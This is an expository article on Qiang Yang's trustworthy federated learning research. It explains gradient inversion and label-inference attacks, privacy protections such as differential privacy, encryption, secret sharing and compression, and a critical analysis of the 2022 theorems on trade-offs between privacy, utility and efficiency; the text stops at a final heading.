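# Qiang Yang's trustworthy federated learning and the trade-off between privacy, utility and efficiency

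## Federated learning and the call for provable guarantees, 2016 to 2022

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several owners without moving the data. The owners instead exchange model information, such as the model's parameters or updates to them computed from each owner's data. Google proposed the method in 2016 for mobile phones. Qiang Yang, a computer scientist in Hong Kong, helped extend it to banks, hospitals and other organisations. With coauthors, chiefly Xiaojin Zhang, Hanlin Gu, Yan Kang, Kai Chen and Lixin Fan, he later argued that such a system is trustworthy only when its designers state which attacks it should withstand and prove that it does. The group also proved theorems on how much accuracy and efficiency a system must lose to gain this protection.

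Yang began teaching at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2001 and ran Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab from 2012 to 2014, according to *YANG Qiang 杨强*, a profile from the university's Guangzhou campus. He took up federated learning while he was also chief AI officer of WeBank, an internet-only bank in Shenzhen. In April 2025 he moved to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU). PolyU's *Prof. YANG Qiang* lists him as chief AI officer, a chair professor, and director of both the Academy for Artificial Intelligence and the Research Institute for Federated Learning. He still held those posts in June 2026, according to PolyU's *Professor Yang Qiang Featured in Global Views Monthly Interview* (2026).

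### A round of training

Suppose three hospitals want to predict strokes, but each has too few patients to train a good model alone. They all start with the same model. Each hospital runs it on its own patients, compares the predictions with what happened, and computes a gradient, which lists how fast and in which direction the error changes as each of the model's parameters increases. The hospital masks the gradient, for instance by encrypting it, and sends it to a server. The server averages the three gradients and returns the result, and each hospital moves its parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error. If the hospitals report 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 for some parameter, the average is 0.2, and with a step size of 0.1 the parameter falls by 0.02. The process repeats until the error stops falling, and all three hospitals end with the same model.

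*Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which established Yang's reputation in the field, called this the horizontal form. The clients (the participating devices or organisations) hold different records with the same features. The paper's example was two regional banks, which share few customers but hold much the same kinds of information about each one.

In vertical federated learning, the clients hold different features of the same records. A bank and an online retailer in one city have mostly the same customers, but the bank knows their income and credit history while the retailer knows what they browse and buy. The two firms first match their customer lists under encryption, so that neither learns who the other's remaining customers are. To fit a linear model, they then need each customer's prediction error, which is the sum of the two firms' partial scores minus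 the true outcome. They exchange partial results in encrypted form, and each firm computes an encrypted gradient for its own parameters and adds a random mask. A third party that holds the key decrypts the masked gradients and sends them back. Each firm ends up with only its own half of the model, so the two must also cooperate to make a prediction.

The motive for federated learning was partly legal. Yang and colleagues described corporate data as isolated islands. Competition and office procedure had long kept the data apart, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and China's laws of 2017 now made combining it riskier. Their definition of federated learning also set a standard for accuracy. If V_SUM is the accuracy of a model trained on all the data in one place and V_FED is that of the federated model, the system has "δ-accuracy loss" when the two differ by less than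 δ. The definition's only privacy condition was that no owner exposes its data to the others.

### Why keeping data local was not enough

A gradient depends on the records that produced it, and if the model is simple enough, anyone who sees the gradient can calculate a record from it. For example, a model might predict wx + b from a single input x, where w is a weight and b is a constant. If r is the prediction minus the true outcome and the error is r², the gradient is 2rx for the weight and 2r for the constant. Dividing the first by the second gives x. If a hospital trains this model on one patient's age and sends the values −50 and −1, the recipient can work out that the patient is 50 years old.

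Deep networks do not in general allow such a division. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, replaced it with a search, now known as gradient inversion. The attacker knows the shared model and has seen one client's gradient, ∇W. The attacker generates a dummy input x′ and a dummy label y′ from random noise, feeds them through the model, and computes the resulting gradient, ∇W′. Unlike in ordinary training, the attacker holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts x′ and y′ to shrink the squared distance ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖², then repeats the process. As the two gradients converge, the dummy input comes to resemble the private one.

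On four image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to faces, the recovered images had a mean squared error below 0.03, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An earlier method had errors above 0.2. With the language model BERT, Zhu and colleagues started from gibberish and recovered nearly legible copies of three private sentences after 30 steps. The search requires a model that can be differentiated twice, so they replaced one standard component of their image network. The search also takes longer when the client averages over more records. They also ran it on networks with random, untrained weights. The experiments therefore show that gradients can expose training data, but not how often this happens in a working system.

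Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, soon removed one weakness of the attack, which was that its search tended to settle on the wrong label. Under the usual loss function for classification, the gradient pushes the score of the true class up and every other score down, so for a single record the signs alone reveal the label. Yang and colleagues had warned in February 2019, before the attack appeared, that the pioneering systems exposed gradients with no security guarantee and that these gradients could leak important information.

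### The semi-honest adversary and four protections

In *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022) define a semi-honest adversary as one who follows the protocol but analyses the information it receives to infer other participants' data. For example, an operator could average the hospitals' gradients correctly, then run gradient inversion on stored copies. A client can defend against this adversary with a protection mechanism, which changes the model information before the client sends it.

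A client can add random noise to the correction it sends to the server. Differential privacy is the usual standard for how much noise to add. It sets a worst-case limit on how far one record can change the distribution of an algorithm's output, so an observer can hardly tell whether a given patient was in the data. The noise also makes the correction less accurate. In Zhu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, noise with a variance of 0.001 lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 73.3% and failed to stop the attack. A variance of 0.01 stopped the attack but lowered accuracy to 45.3%.

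Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up gradients while they are encrypted, so it never sees readable values, and the model loses little or no accuracy. But it requires extra computation and communication, which Zhang and colleagues judged too heavy for networks with billions of parameters.

With secret sharing, a client splits each number into random-looking pieces and gives them to different parties. For example, 7 might become 19 and −12. Each party adds up the pieces it holds from all clients, and only combining these totals reveals the sum of the original numbers. The scheme requires many messages, and it no longer protects the clients' numbers if the parties pool their pieces.

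A client can compress what it sends, for example by dropping the smallest entries of its gradient or withholding some layers of the network. Zhu and colleagues found that dropping more than 20% of the entries defeated their attack.

### From "secure" to "trustworthy"

In their early papers on the subject, Yang and his colleagues were confident that protecting data need not make a model less accurate. *A Secure Federated Transfer Learning Framework* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, including Yang, 2018) presented a way to transfer knowledge from one organisation's data to another's with the same accuracy as an unprotected method. The 2019 paper proposed "secure federated learning" as a general framework, with a security definition for each form. The horizontal definition assumed honest clients and an honest-but-curious server, and the vertical one assumed honest-but-curious clients. Yang and colleagues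 called their encrypted vertical regression lossless because each firm receives exactly the gradients it would have received had the two pooled their data. They acknowledged that adding noise usually trades accuracy for privacy, but their own protocol used encryption, which instead required more time and network traffic.

In the summer of 2020, Yang addressed the trade-off directly in *Balancing Efficiency and Security in Federated Learning*, a keynote at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. He said that differential privacy keeps a federated system efficient but may degrade its security. He proposed a network with two heads, one public and one secret, in which the secret part perturbs the gradients that the client shares, and he called this combination preferable to mechanisms based on differential privacy. The evidence behind this line of work appeared the same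 summer in *Rethinking Privacy Preserving Deep Learning*, which Yang coauthored. In it, Fan, Ng and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy each protection gave up against how much it leaked under several kinds of attack. They also treated reconstructing the data as solving a noisy system of linear equations, and proved that the attacker must fail when a stated condition on that system does not hold.

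Gu, Fan and colleagues (2021) then proposed a new measure of privacy in *Federated Deep Learning with Bayesian Privacy*. They found that homomorphic encryption was almost useless in practice for very large networks, and that differential privacy let attackers recover images at pixel level even after the client had added significant noise. Their measure compares the attacker's initial beliefs about the private data, a distribution F₀, with the attacker's beliefs after seeing the protected model information and running an attack, a distribution F_A. The leakage is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, KL(F₀ ‖ F_A), which is zero if the attacker's beliefs don't change. Gu and colleagues considered the measure's main advance to be that it accounts for both the protection and the attack, because they thought an estimate that ignored actual attacks was too loose to be accurate.

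A leakage figure of this kind applies to only one pairing of protection and attack, and a better attack can raise it. A differential-privacy guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses and whatever the attacker already knows. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this weakness with an upper bound on leakage meant to cover every Bayesian attack. The complaint against differential privacy also seems too strong. In Zhu and colleagues' test, enough noise did stop the attack but ruined accuracy, so the dispute is over how much accuracy is lost. And noise of a given size provides differential privacy only if the client also limits how much one record can change the gradient.

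Gu and colleagues' own remedy was to split the network. Each client shares only the public layers and adjusts the private ones with a secret "passport", an extra input that sets the scale of each private layer's output. They reported high accuracy with little computation, and a proof that the passport resists reconstruction.

In the introduction to the March 2022 paper, the group turned these concerns into two requirements. A secure federated learning scheme must let several parties train models and make predictions jointly without exchanging private data, and it must have "clearly defined threat models and security guarantees" under those models. A threat model defines who the attacker is, what they see and what they may do. Under the second requirement, a system cannot be called private merely because the data never moved. This requirement also led the group to ask what a guarantee requires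 giving up, and in the same paper they proved a lower bound on the combined loss of privacy and model performance.

In his December 2022 lecture slides, *Trustworthy Federated Learning*, Yang (2022) asked whether gradients are safe to share. He proposed encrypting them homomorphically, so that nothing leaks to a semi-honest server if the encryption scheme is secure. This is the kind of guarantee called for in the March paper, with its conditions stated. Besides privacy, Yang listed model protection, intellectual property rights in the model, explainability and open source as parts of trustworthiness. Several slides covered watermarks that the owners of a stolen model could use to prove it is theirs.

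### Wider definitions, and clients who cheat

Yang never confined the word "trustworthy" to theorems. The workshop on trustworthy federated learning that he organised with Fan and four others in 2022 included fairness, interpretability, auditability and robustness to misbehaviour among its themes (IJCAI, *Accepted Workshops*, 2022). The theorems, however, deal with privacy and its trade-offs with utility and efficiency, and surveys by other groups give privacy less prominence. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023; a different Zhang) set it beside robustness and security in *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning*. In *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues (2025) work from the European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI: privacy, human oversight, technical robustness, transparency, fairness, societal well-being and accountability.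 They remark that researchers often consider privacy the easier part, because federated learning began with it in mind.

The two approaches are less opposed than their labels make them sound. For attacks that infer private data, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues name the accuracy lost to differential privacy as the most critical open challenge, and Yang's group set out to quantify that same loss. Still, success on one aspect of trustworthiness may be a poor guide to success on another. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) scored clients on how much each contributed to several aspects of a trustworthy model and found no statistical correlation between the scores.

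A guarantee against semi-honest adversaries does not protect against a client who breaks the protocol. A hospital could label its stroke patients healthy, through malice or a database error, and send the resulting gradient correctly encrypted. The server would add it to the others and the model would get worse. A subtler attacker could plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only on inputs with a chosen feature. A free rider could contribute no data and still collect the finished model. Cheating can also breach privacy. Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that in their vertical protocol, a firm that submits only one non-zero input can learn the other firm's partial score for the corresponding customer, though not the data behind it. The semi-honest assumption remains common. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) bases its privacy guarantees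 on an honest-but-curious server and warns that stronger threats need further defences.

A designer cannot simply add defences against poisoning, because they can conflict with privacy protections. Yang's 2022 slides include a method for catching clients who collude to spoil the model. It compares clients' updates over many rounds and flags groups whose updates are too similar, so the server must be able to tell one client's update from another's. But the same slides describe a round of training in which the server adds up the updates without learning anything about any participant. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues list a method that protects against both poisoning and inference as work the field has still to do.

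## The 2022 theorem on privacy and model performance

In March 2022, Xiaojin Zhang, Hanlin Gu, Lixin Fan, Kai Chen and Yang proved a lower bound which implies that, under certain conditions, a client who prevents an attacker from learning about its data must accept a worse model. The setting is horizontal federated learning with a semi-honest server. They called the result a "no free lunch theorem" after a 1997 result by David Wolpert and William Macready, who proved that an optimisation algorithm that does well on one class of problems does worse on the rest. The resemblance is loose, because the 2022 theorem concerns a trade-off between two losses within a single problem.

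### Leakage, utility loss and distortion

The attacker begins with beliefs about a client's data, in the form of a probability for each dataset the client might hold. On receiving some model information w, the attacker updates these beliefs with Bayes' theorem. A Bayesian inference attack then picks the dataset d that maximises

log f(w | d) + log f(d).

The term log f(w | d) measures how well d would explain w, and log f(d) measures how plausible d was beforehand. Gradient inversion follows this pattern, measuring fit by how close the two gradients are. Prior knowledge helps the attacker. For example, someone who knows that a photograph shows a cat can start the search from an average picture of a cat. Zhang and colleagues consider only attacks that run in polynomial time, which excludes breaking encryption by trying every key.

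Leakage measures the change in all the attacker's beliefs, not just the best guess. Let F_B be the beliefs before seeing anything, F_O the beliefs after seeing unprotected information, and F_A the beliefs after seeing protected information. A client's Bayesian privacy leakage is

ε_p = √JS(F_A ‖ F_B),

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. Leakage can never exceed √(ln 2), about 0.83. For the whole system, ε_p is the average over clients. Unlike the group's 2021 measure, this one obeys the triangle inequality, which the proof needs: the direct distance between two distributions is never longer than a detour through a third.

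The utility loss ε_u is the expected performance of the final model without protection minus its expected performance with protection. If protection lowers accuracy from 0.76 to 0.73, ε_u is 0.03.

Distortion is the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of model information with and without protection. It is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions. If some entry of a gradient exceeds 1 in 30% of unprotected runs and 50% of protected ones, the distortion is at least 0.2. A distortion of 1 means that the two distributions do not overlap.

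### The proof in three steps

The proof starts from the triangle inequality:

√JS(F_O ‖ F_B) ≤ √JS(F_A ‖ F_B) + √JS(F_A ‖ F_O).

The left-hand side, averaged over clients, is the constant C1, which measures how much the attacker would learn without any protection. Since √JS(F_A ‖ F_B) is the leakage, reducing it below C1 requires a gap between F_A and F_O.

The next step limits that gap by the distortion of the client's model information:

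√JS(F_A ‖ F_O) ≤ ½(e^(2ξ) − 1) · TV.

Here ξ is the most that any possible message could change the attacker's belief in any dataset, on a logarithmic scale. If ξ = 1, no message can multiply or divide a belief by more than e, about 2.7. Beliefs after two different messages can then differ by a factor of at most e². If protection only slightly changes how likely each message is, the attacker's average beliefs can only move slightly too. Together, these two steps give a lower bound on leakage:

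ε_p ≥ C1 − ½(e^(2ξ) − 1) · TV,

with TV averaged over clients. A client who wants leakage below C1 must therefore distort what it sends.

The last step connects distortion to performance. For the aggregated model,

ε_u ≥ (Δ/2) · TV.

The paper's Assumption 4.1 is that Δ, a gap in performance, is positive. Δ is the largest gap for which protected training has a probability of at most TV/2 of producing a model within that gap of the best. The proof also assumes that unprotected training always produces a best-performing model. Under these assumptions, protection moves a share TV of the probability away from the models that unprotected training would produce, and at least half of this share goes to models that are worse than the best by more than Δ.

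Combining the three steps gives the theorem:

ε_p + C · ε_u ≥ C1, with C = γ(e^(2ξ) − 1)/Δ.

The factor γ is the average distortion of the clients' information divided by the distortion of the aggregated model. The published constant has 4Δ where it should have Δ, so it is a quarter of the correct size. The appendix derives it from the bounds on leakage and utility loss without showing the arithmetic, but those bounds give ½ divided by Δ/2, which is 1/Δ. The error does not change the form of the theorem, but it makes the minimum utility loss four times too large. *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) repeats the incorrect constant.

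### A worked example

Suppose C1 is 0.3, Δ is 0.1, and the clients' information and the aggregated model are equally distorted, so γ = 1. The two distortions are exactly equal when identical clients add Gaussian noise, because averaging rescales the protected and unprotected distributions in the same way.

If ξ = 1, then C = (e² − 1)/0.1, or about 64. Reducing leakage to zero then lowers accuracy by at least 0.3/64, or 0.0047, which is about half a percentage point. If a client allows a leakage of 0.1, accuracy still falls by at least 0.0031.

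If ξ = 5, C rises to about 220,000, and the minimum loss for zero leakage falls to 0.0000014, which is too small for any real test of a model to detect. The bound weakens as the possible leakage grows, because e^(2ξ) grows fast. For a message to raise the attacker's belief in one dataset from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, ξ must be about 6.9, which lowers the minimum loss to 0.00000003.

In the simplest attacks, ξ is infinite. For example, if a hospital sends the gradient of a one-input model, an attacker can work out the patient's age exactly and assign zero probability to every other age. The theorem then allows complete privacy with any nonzero loss of utility, so it is least informative about the severe leaks that prompted the research.

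### Gaussian noise

Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to a client that adds Gaussian noise to its parameters. Before protection, parameter i varies around its mean with variance σ_i², and the noise adds a variance of σ² to each parameter. The size of the noise relative to this natural variation is

s = σ² · √(Σ 1/σ_i⁴).

By a result of Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, the distortion lies between 1/100 and 3/2 of s, or of 1 if s is larger than 1. Substituting the upper figure into the bound on leakage gives

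ε_p ≥ C1 − ¾(e^(2ξ) − 1) · min{1, s}.

The group also proved that the utility loss cannot exceed the distortion multiplied by the highest possible utility. If utility is accuracy, ε_u is therefore at most 1.5s.

The printed constants also differ here. In the main text, the March paper divides the noise term by the number of clients, and the later paper uses 1/100 instead of 3/2. Both appendices have 3/2, which follows from the proof.

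For example, suppose a model has 100 parameters, each with a variance of 1, and C1 = 0.3 and ξ = 1 as before. Noise with a variance of 0.001 gives s = 0.01. Leakage is then at least 0.25, and accuracy falls by at most 1.5 percentage points. If the noise variance is ten times larger, the lower bound on leakage is negative and so no longer restricts leakage.

These formulas give a lower bound on privacy leakage, which falls as the client adds noise, and an upper bound on utility loss, which rises. They do not prove that leakage itself falls or that the model gets worse, so a client could not use them to work out how much noise is enough to be safe.

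### What the theorem assumes about performance

The link between distortion and utility loss depends heavily on Assumption 4.1. Distortion never exceeds 1, so the assumption requires at least half of the possible protected models to fall short of the best by more than Δ. In the later paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption makes most distorted parameters suboptimal, and they limit their conclusion to "certain scenarios".

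The proof assumes that unprotected training always produces a best-performing model. This assumption alone implies an average utility loss of at least Δ/2, whether or not the client's protection keeps anything private. In the worked example, Δ/2 is 0.05, more than ten times the loss that the theorem derives from privacy when ξ = 1.

The two premises also exclude mild protection. If the distortion of the aggregated model is 0.2, at least 80% of protected models would still be among the best, but Assumption 4.1 allows at most 10% to be at or near the best. The premises are compatible only when this distortion is at least two-thirds. Protection that cancels out of the aggregate, such as secret sharing, does not distort the aggregated model and so falls outside the assumption.

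The later paper uses the assumption to derive a lower bound of (Δ/200) · min{1, s} on the utility loss from Gaussian noise. But an unprotected Gaussian model can take any parameter values, so if every unprotected model were optimal, every possible model would be too, and noise could do no harm. The premises can hold only in the limiting case where unprotected training always gives the same model. In that case, any Gaussian noise produces a distortion of 1, and Δ is the median loss that the noise causes. The bound then adds only that the average loss is at least half the median loss, which is true of any quantity that cannot be negative.

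The lower bound on leakage in terms of distortion still holds despite these objections, because it requires no assumption about performance. The group's most firmly established result is that a client cannot reduce leakage without changing the distribution of what it sends. How much this change harms the model depends on the task and the method of protection.

### What the leakage figure leaves out

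A privacy guarantee has to set an upper limit on leakage. In the March paper, a system has ε-Bayesian privacy if its leakage ε_p never exceeds ε, and the designer's task is to minimise utility loss within that limit. The theorem, however, gives a lower bound on leakage, so it can show that a system with too little distortion fails to meet the limit, but not that any system meets it.

In defining leakage, Zhang and colleagues obtain F_A by averaging the attacker's updated beliefs over the messages the client might send. By the law of total probability, updated beliefs averaged over all possible messages equal the original beliefs, so leakage would always be zero if the average covered every dataset the client might have held. The March paper prints the unprotected distribution in the formula for F_A, and the later paper corrects it to the protected one.

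Suppose that half of all patients have had a stroke and that a hospital's message about a patient is correct three times in four. An attacker who sees the message "stroke" puts the probability that the patient had one at 0.75, and an attacker who sees "no stroke" puts it at 0.25. Both messages are equally common across all patients, so the average belief is 0.5, the same as before the message. For a patient who did have a stroke, the message is "stroke" three times in four, so the average belief is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.625, and the leakage is about 0.09. The definition therefore makes sense only if the client's actual data determines the distribution of messages.

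The proof also assumes that the attacker draws the same conclusion from a given message whether or not the client protected it. The step from distortion to beliefs therefore does not cover an attacker who knows how the client adds noise, because that attacker would interpret a noisy message differently.

Because ε_p is an average, it can hide serious breaches even when read correctly. If one client in a hundred reveals everything and the others nothing, ε_p is below 0.01. Averaging over messages has a similar effect. If the attacker considers 1,000 records equally likely, and one message in a hundred reveals the true record while the rest reveal nothing, leakage is about 0.05. The March paper mentions taking the maximum over clients instead, which would show the first kind of breach but not the second.

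### Comparison with differential privacy

Differential privacy does not have this weakness with rare messages, because its worst-case limit applies to every output. Bayesian leakage also depends on the prior, F_B, which the designer has to guess. However, it can describe how much a particular attacker would gain, which may be little if the attacker already knows a great deal.

The March paper links the two approaches through "maximum Bayesian privacy", which a mechanism has at level ξ if no output changes the attacker's belief in any dataset by more than a factor of e^ξ. Zhang and colleagues state that such a mechanism is 2ξ-differentially private. Their proof, however, compares beliefs about one dataset after two different outputs, while differential privacy compares the probability of one output under two different datasets. Zhang, Fei and Chen (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay between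 Local Differential Privacy, Average Bayesian Privacy*, supplied the missing step with Bayes' theorem:

f(w | d) / f(w | d′) = (f(d | w) / f(d)) ÷ (f(d′ | w) / f(d′)).

Each of the two ratios on the right lies between e^(−ξ) and e^ξ, so their quotient is at most e^(2ξ). This bound gives local differential privacy, a strict form that covers any two datasets a client might hold, however different. They proved the converse too, that ξ-local differential privacy gives maximum Bayesian privacy at level ξ. They assumed the attacker initially considers all datasets equally likely, but both results hold for any prior that rules out no dataset.

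Zhang, Fei and Chen also bounded average leakage from above. If the attacker's prior is accurate, a mechanism with maximum Bayesian privacy at level ξ has

ε_p ≤ √(½ξ(e^ξ − 1)).

For ξ = 0.1, leakage is at most about 0.07. For ξ = 1, the formula gives a bound of 0.93, which is higher than leakage can be. Strong local differential privacy thus provides the upper limit on leakage that the 2022 theorem lacks.

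Researchers have also proved limits on the accuracy possible under differential privacy. Zhang and colleagues cite a result that the worst-case error grows at least in proportion to 1/ε as the privacy parameter ε shrinks, and contrast it with their own bound on a weighted sum. For federated learning, *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error of any procedure that meets a stated privacy standard within a fixed number of rounds. The proof derives the error from the information that the privacy requirement removes, which in effect shrinks each client's sample. One of the paper's algorithms comes within a logarithmic factor of the bound, so the bound is close to the lowest achievable error. The 2022 theorem instead assumes that protected models perform poorly, and it comes with no method that attains its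 bound.

Zhang and colleagues argued for their framework on the grounds that it covers encryption, while differential privacy and its variants cannot. This is true of the standard definition of differential privacy, which allows the attacker unlimited computing power, enough to decrypt a client's gradient. But in 2009 Mironov, Pandey, Reingold and Vadhan proposed computational differential privacy, which considers only attackers with limited computing power, and Zhang, Fei and Chen list it among the established definitions. The March paper similarly restricts attacks to polynomial time. Without that restriction, encrypted gradients would leak under its definition too.

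In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published a different result under a similar title, *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. They proved that no method can offer both privacy and useful answers without some assumption about how the data arose, because for any useful method there is a possible source of data for which its answer reveals a secret. They were partly responding to claims that differential privacy needs no such assumptions. When records are correlated, as among friends in a social network, deleting one person's record may not remove the traces that person left in other people's records. The theorem supports the group's decision to make the attacker's prior explicit, and it implies that a leakage figure calculated for one prior guarantees nothing about an attacker with a different prior.

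## Adding efficiency: the three-way theorem and four kinds of protection

The March 2022 theorem has no term for time or network traffic, and the main drawback of encryption is that it increases both. In September, Xiaojin Zhang, Yan Kang, Kai Chen, Lixin Fan and Yang added such a term in *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning*, which *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* published in 2023. They also extended the analysis to vertical federated learning, where they studied the threat of one client inferring another's labels, the outcomes that the model learns to predict.

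### Inferring labels from gradients

Suppose a retailer and a bank train a model to predict which customers will default on a loan, and only the bank knows who defaulted. For each customer, the retailer sends a score computed from its own data. The bank combines this with its own score, compares the prediction with the outcome, and returns a gradient that the retailer uses to update its half of the model. If the bank simply adds the scores and converts the total into a probability p of default, the gradient under the usual loss function is p − 1 for a customer who defaulted and p for one who did not. With p = 0.1, the retailer receives −0.9 for a defaulter and 0.1 for a non-defaulter, so the sign reveals the label, as in Zhao and colleagues' attack. Another attack uses the size of the gradient, which is generally larger for defaulters (the positive class).

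Zhang and colleagues treat both as Bayesian inference attacks in which the gradient is the model information and the labels are the private data. They exclude attacks that accumulate information over several rounds. The sign attack rules out one label completely, so ξ is infinite and the theorem sets no meaningful limit, as in the earlier example of the patient's age.

### Efficiency reduction and Assumption 4.2

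The efficiency reduction ε_e is the expected resource use for a client's protected message minus that for its unprotected message, averaged over clients. Resource use can mean the number of bits sent or the resources needed for training. If encryption turns every 1 MB update into 3 MB, ε_e is 2 MB.

To connect this cost to distortion, Zhang and colleagues assume that protection usually makes messages more expensive. Their Assumption 4.2 takes as its reference point the costliest unprotected message, whose cost we can call c. The constant Ξ is the most by which any protected message undercuts c. Among the messages that protection makes more likely, some cost at least c + 2Ξ and become at least twice as likely. The assumption is that Ξ is positive and that these expensive messages have a higher total probability than the rest of the group. The difference between the two probabilities, divided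 by the distortion, is Γ. It follows that

ε_e ≥ Ξ · Γ · TV,

with TV averaged over clients.

The assumption is close to the conclusion, and it has two odd consequences. Because Ξ must be positive, at least one protected message must have a cost below c, so a scheme whose encrypted messages are all larger than any unprotected one violates the assumption. Since no message has a negative cost, Ξ cannot exceed c, and the bound can never establish an increase of more than c. Replacing Ξ with a larger number fixes both problems, and the proof still works as long as the high-cost messages, redefined to match, outweigh the rest.

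### Averaging two bounds

The earlier bound on leakage was ε_p ≥ C1 − C2 · TV, where C2 = ½(e^(2ξ) − 1). Combining it with the new bound on efficiency gives

ε_p + C_x · ε_e ≥ C1, with C_x = C2/(ΞΓ).

The March theorem gives ε_p + C_d · ε_u ≥ C1, where C_d is the constant previously called C. Adding the two inequalities and dividing by two gives the three-way theorem:

ε_p + (C_d/2) · ε_u + (C_x/2) · ε_e ≥ C1.

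This average is weaker than the two inequalities it combines. In the earlier example, C1 was 0.3 and C_d was about 64. Suppose also that Ξ is 1 MB and Γ is 0.5, so that C_x is about 6.4 per megabyte. For zero leakage, the separate inequalities require an accuracy loss of at least 0.0047 and at least 0.047 MB of extra traffic. The three-way formula alone would allow no loss of accuracy if the extra traffic reached 0.094 MB. Under the formula's own assumptions, however, a designer must accept both losses and cannot use extra bandwidth to avoid the loss of accuracy.

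### Homomorphic encryption

Zhang and colleagues analyse the Paillier scheme, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers produces an encryption of their sum. The public key includes a number n, the product of two secret primes, and encrypted numbers lie below n². With the toy primes 3 and 5, n is 15 and n² is 225. One client might encrypt 2 as 158, and another 3 as 154. The server multiplies 158 by 154, divides by 225 and keeps the remainder, 32. A client with the private key decrypts 32 as 5.

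The March paper used a different encryption scheme and considered two cases. If the server lacks the private key, leakage is zero but the utility loss is at least C1/C, because the server evaluates a model that is still encrypted. If the server has the key, the utility loss is zero but leakage is at least C1. Neither case matches the usual arrangement, in which the clients hold the key and the server does not. The September paper adopts this arrangement. The clients decrypt the same model they would have obtained without protection, so encryption reduces efficiency but causes no utility loss. For encryption, this removes the trade-off between privacy and accuracy that the March paper described.

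The September paper's lower bound on leakage under Paillier is

ε_p ≥ C1 − C2 · [1 − (2δ/n²)^m],

where m is the number of parameters. The constant δ is a small width that Zhang and colleagues give each unencrypted number so that they can compare its distribution with that of the encrypted one. They suggest using the bound to choose n. But if n has 2,048 bits, the bracket differs from 1 by less than 10^(−1000), so a longer key makes no practical difference to the bound.

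With C1 = 0.3 and ξ = 1, C2 is about 3.2, and the formula requires only that leakage be at least −2.9. The bound is negative for any realistic key. It is also negative for other values of ξ, because the definition of ξ limits C1 to ½(e^ξ − 1), which is less than half of C2. The bound is therefore consistent with zero leakage, in agreement with the March paper, but does not prove it. The proof comes from the security of the encryption scheme.

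That guarantee applies to the server. The clients can decrypt the sum, and if there are only two of them, each can subtract its own gradient and recover the other's exactly.

### Secret sharing

A common way to hide individual updates from the server combines secret sharing with random masks. Suppose three hospitals hold the values 2, 5 and −1. The first and second agree on the random number 40, the first and third on 13, and the second and third on 8. In each pair, the first one listed adds the number to its value and the other subtracts it. The hospitals send 55, −27 and −22, which sum to 6, the same as the original values. If the third hospital disconnects before sending its value, 13 and 8 no longer cancel. The hospitals therefore distribute shares of the keys that generate their masks, so the remaining hospitals can help the server reconstruct the missing hospital's masks and remove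 them.

Because the masks cancel, Zhang and colleagues give secret sharing a utility loss of zero in the September paper. They say it is not guaranteed to satisfy Assumption 4.2, and they derive no bound on its efficiency, so the three-way theorem does not apply to it. One reason is that their definition calculates overhead from the content of each message. A masked number can take as many bits as the original, while the overhead comes from agreeing on keys, distributing shares and handling dropouts.

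Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, tested this approach on recordings of brain activity with 10, 40 and 70 simulated clients. To limit traffic, each client exchanged masks with a fixed number of neighbours instead of all the others. Defences against a dishonest server added computation and communication and made rounds longer. Before masking, the clients also capped the size of their updates and rounded them to whole numbers. The masks cancel exactly, but the capping and rounding can make the final model differ slightly from an unprotected one.

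### Compression

In the March paper's version of compression, each client withholds some entries of its update and the server replaces them with random guesses. The bounds depend on h, the Hellinger distance between the distribution of the withheld entries and that of the guesses. Utility loss is at most a constant times h, and leakage is at least C1 − √2 · C2 · h. If the guesses follow the same distribution as the withheld entries, h is zero, so no utility is lost, but leakage is at least C1.

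In the September version, a client keeps entry i with probability ρ_i and otherwise sends zero. The distortion is D = 1 − ρ_1ρ_2…ρ_m, which gives

- ε_p ≥ C1 − C2 · D
- ε_u ≥ (Δ/2) · D
- ε_e ≥ ΞΓ · D.

A large distortion is not evidence of privacy, because D approaches 1 quickly as the number of entries grows, even if the client keeps almost all of them. If a client keeps each of 1,000 entries with probability 0.99, D is 0.99996. With the same C1 and C2 as before, the bound on leakage is then negative, but the attacker still receives about 990 of the entries. Removing so few would not stop the gradient inversion that Zhu and colleagues tested.

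The bound on efficiency is harder to justify. In this part of the paper, Zhang and colleagues measure efficiency by communication. A client that drops entries sends less data, apart from the small amount needed to mark which entries are missing. No compressed message can then be larger than the largest full one, so Assumption 4.2 fails and the efficiency reduction is negative.

One could reply that compressed gradients are less accurate, so training may need more rounds. The definition of efficiency allows training cost as a measure but assigns it to individual messages, whereas the number of rounds depends on the whole training process. Total traffic may also fall even if training needs more rounds. If training normally takes 100 rounds of 1 MB each and compression halves each message, total traffic increases only if training needs more than 200 rounds. Zhang and colleagues present no measurements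 that would show whether it rises or falls.

### What "in certain scenarios" means

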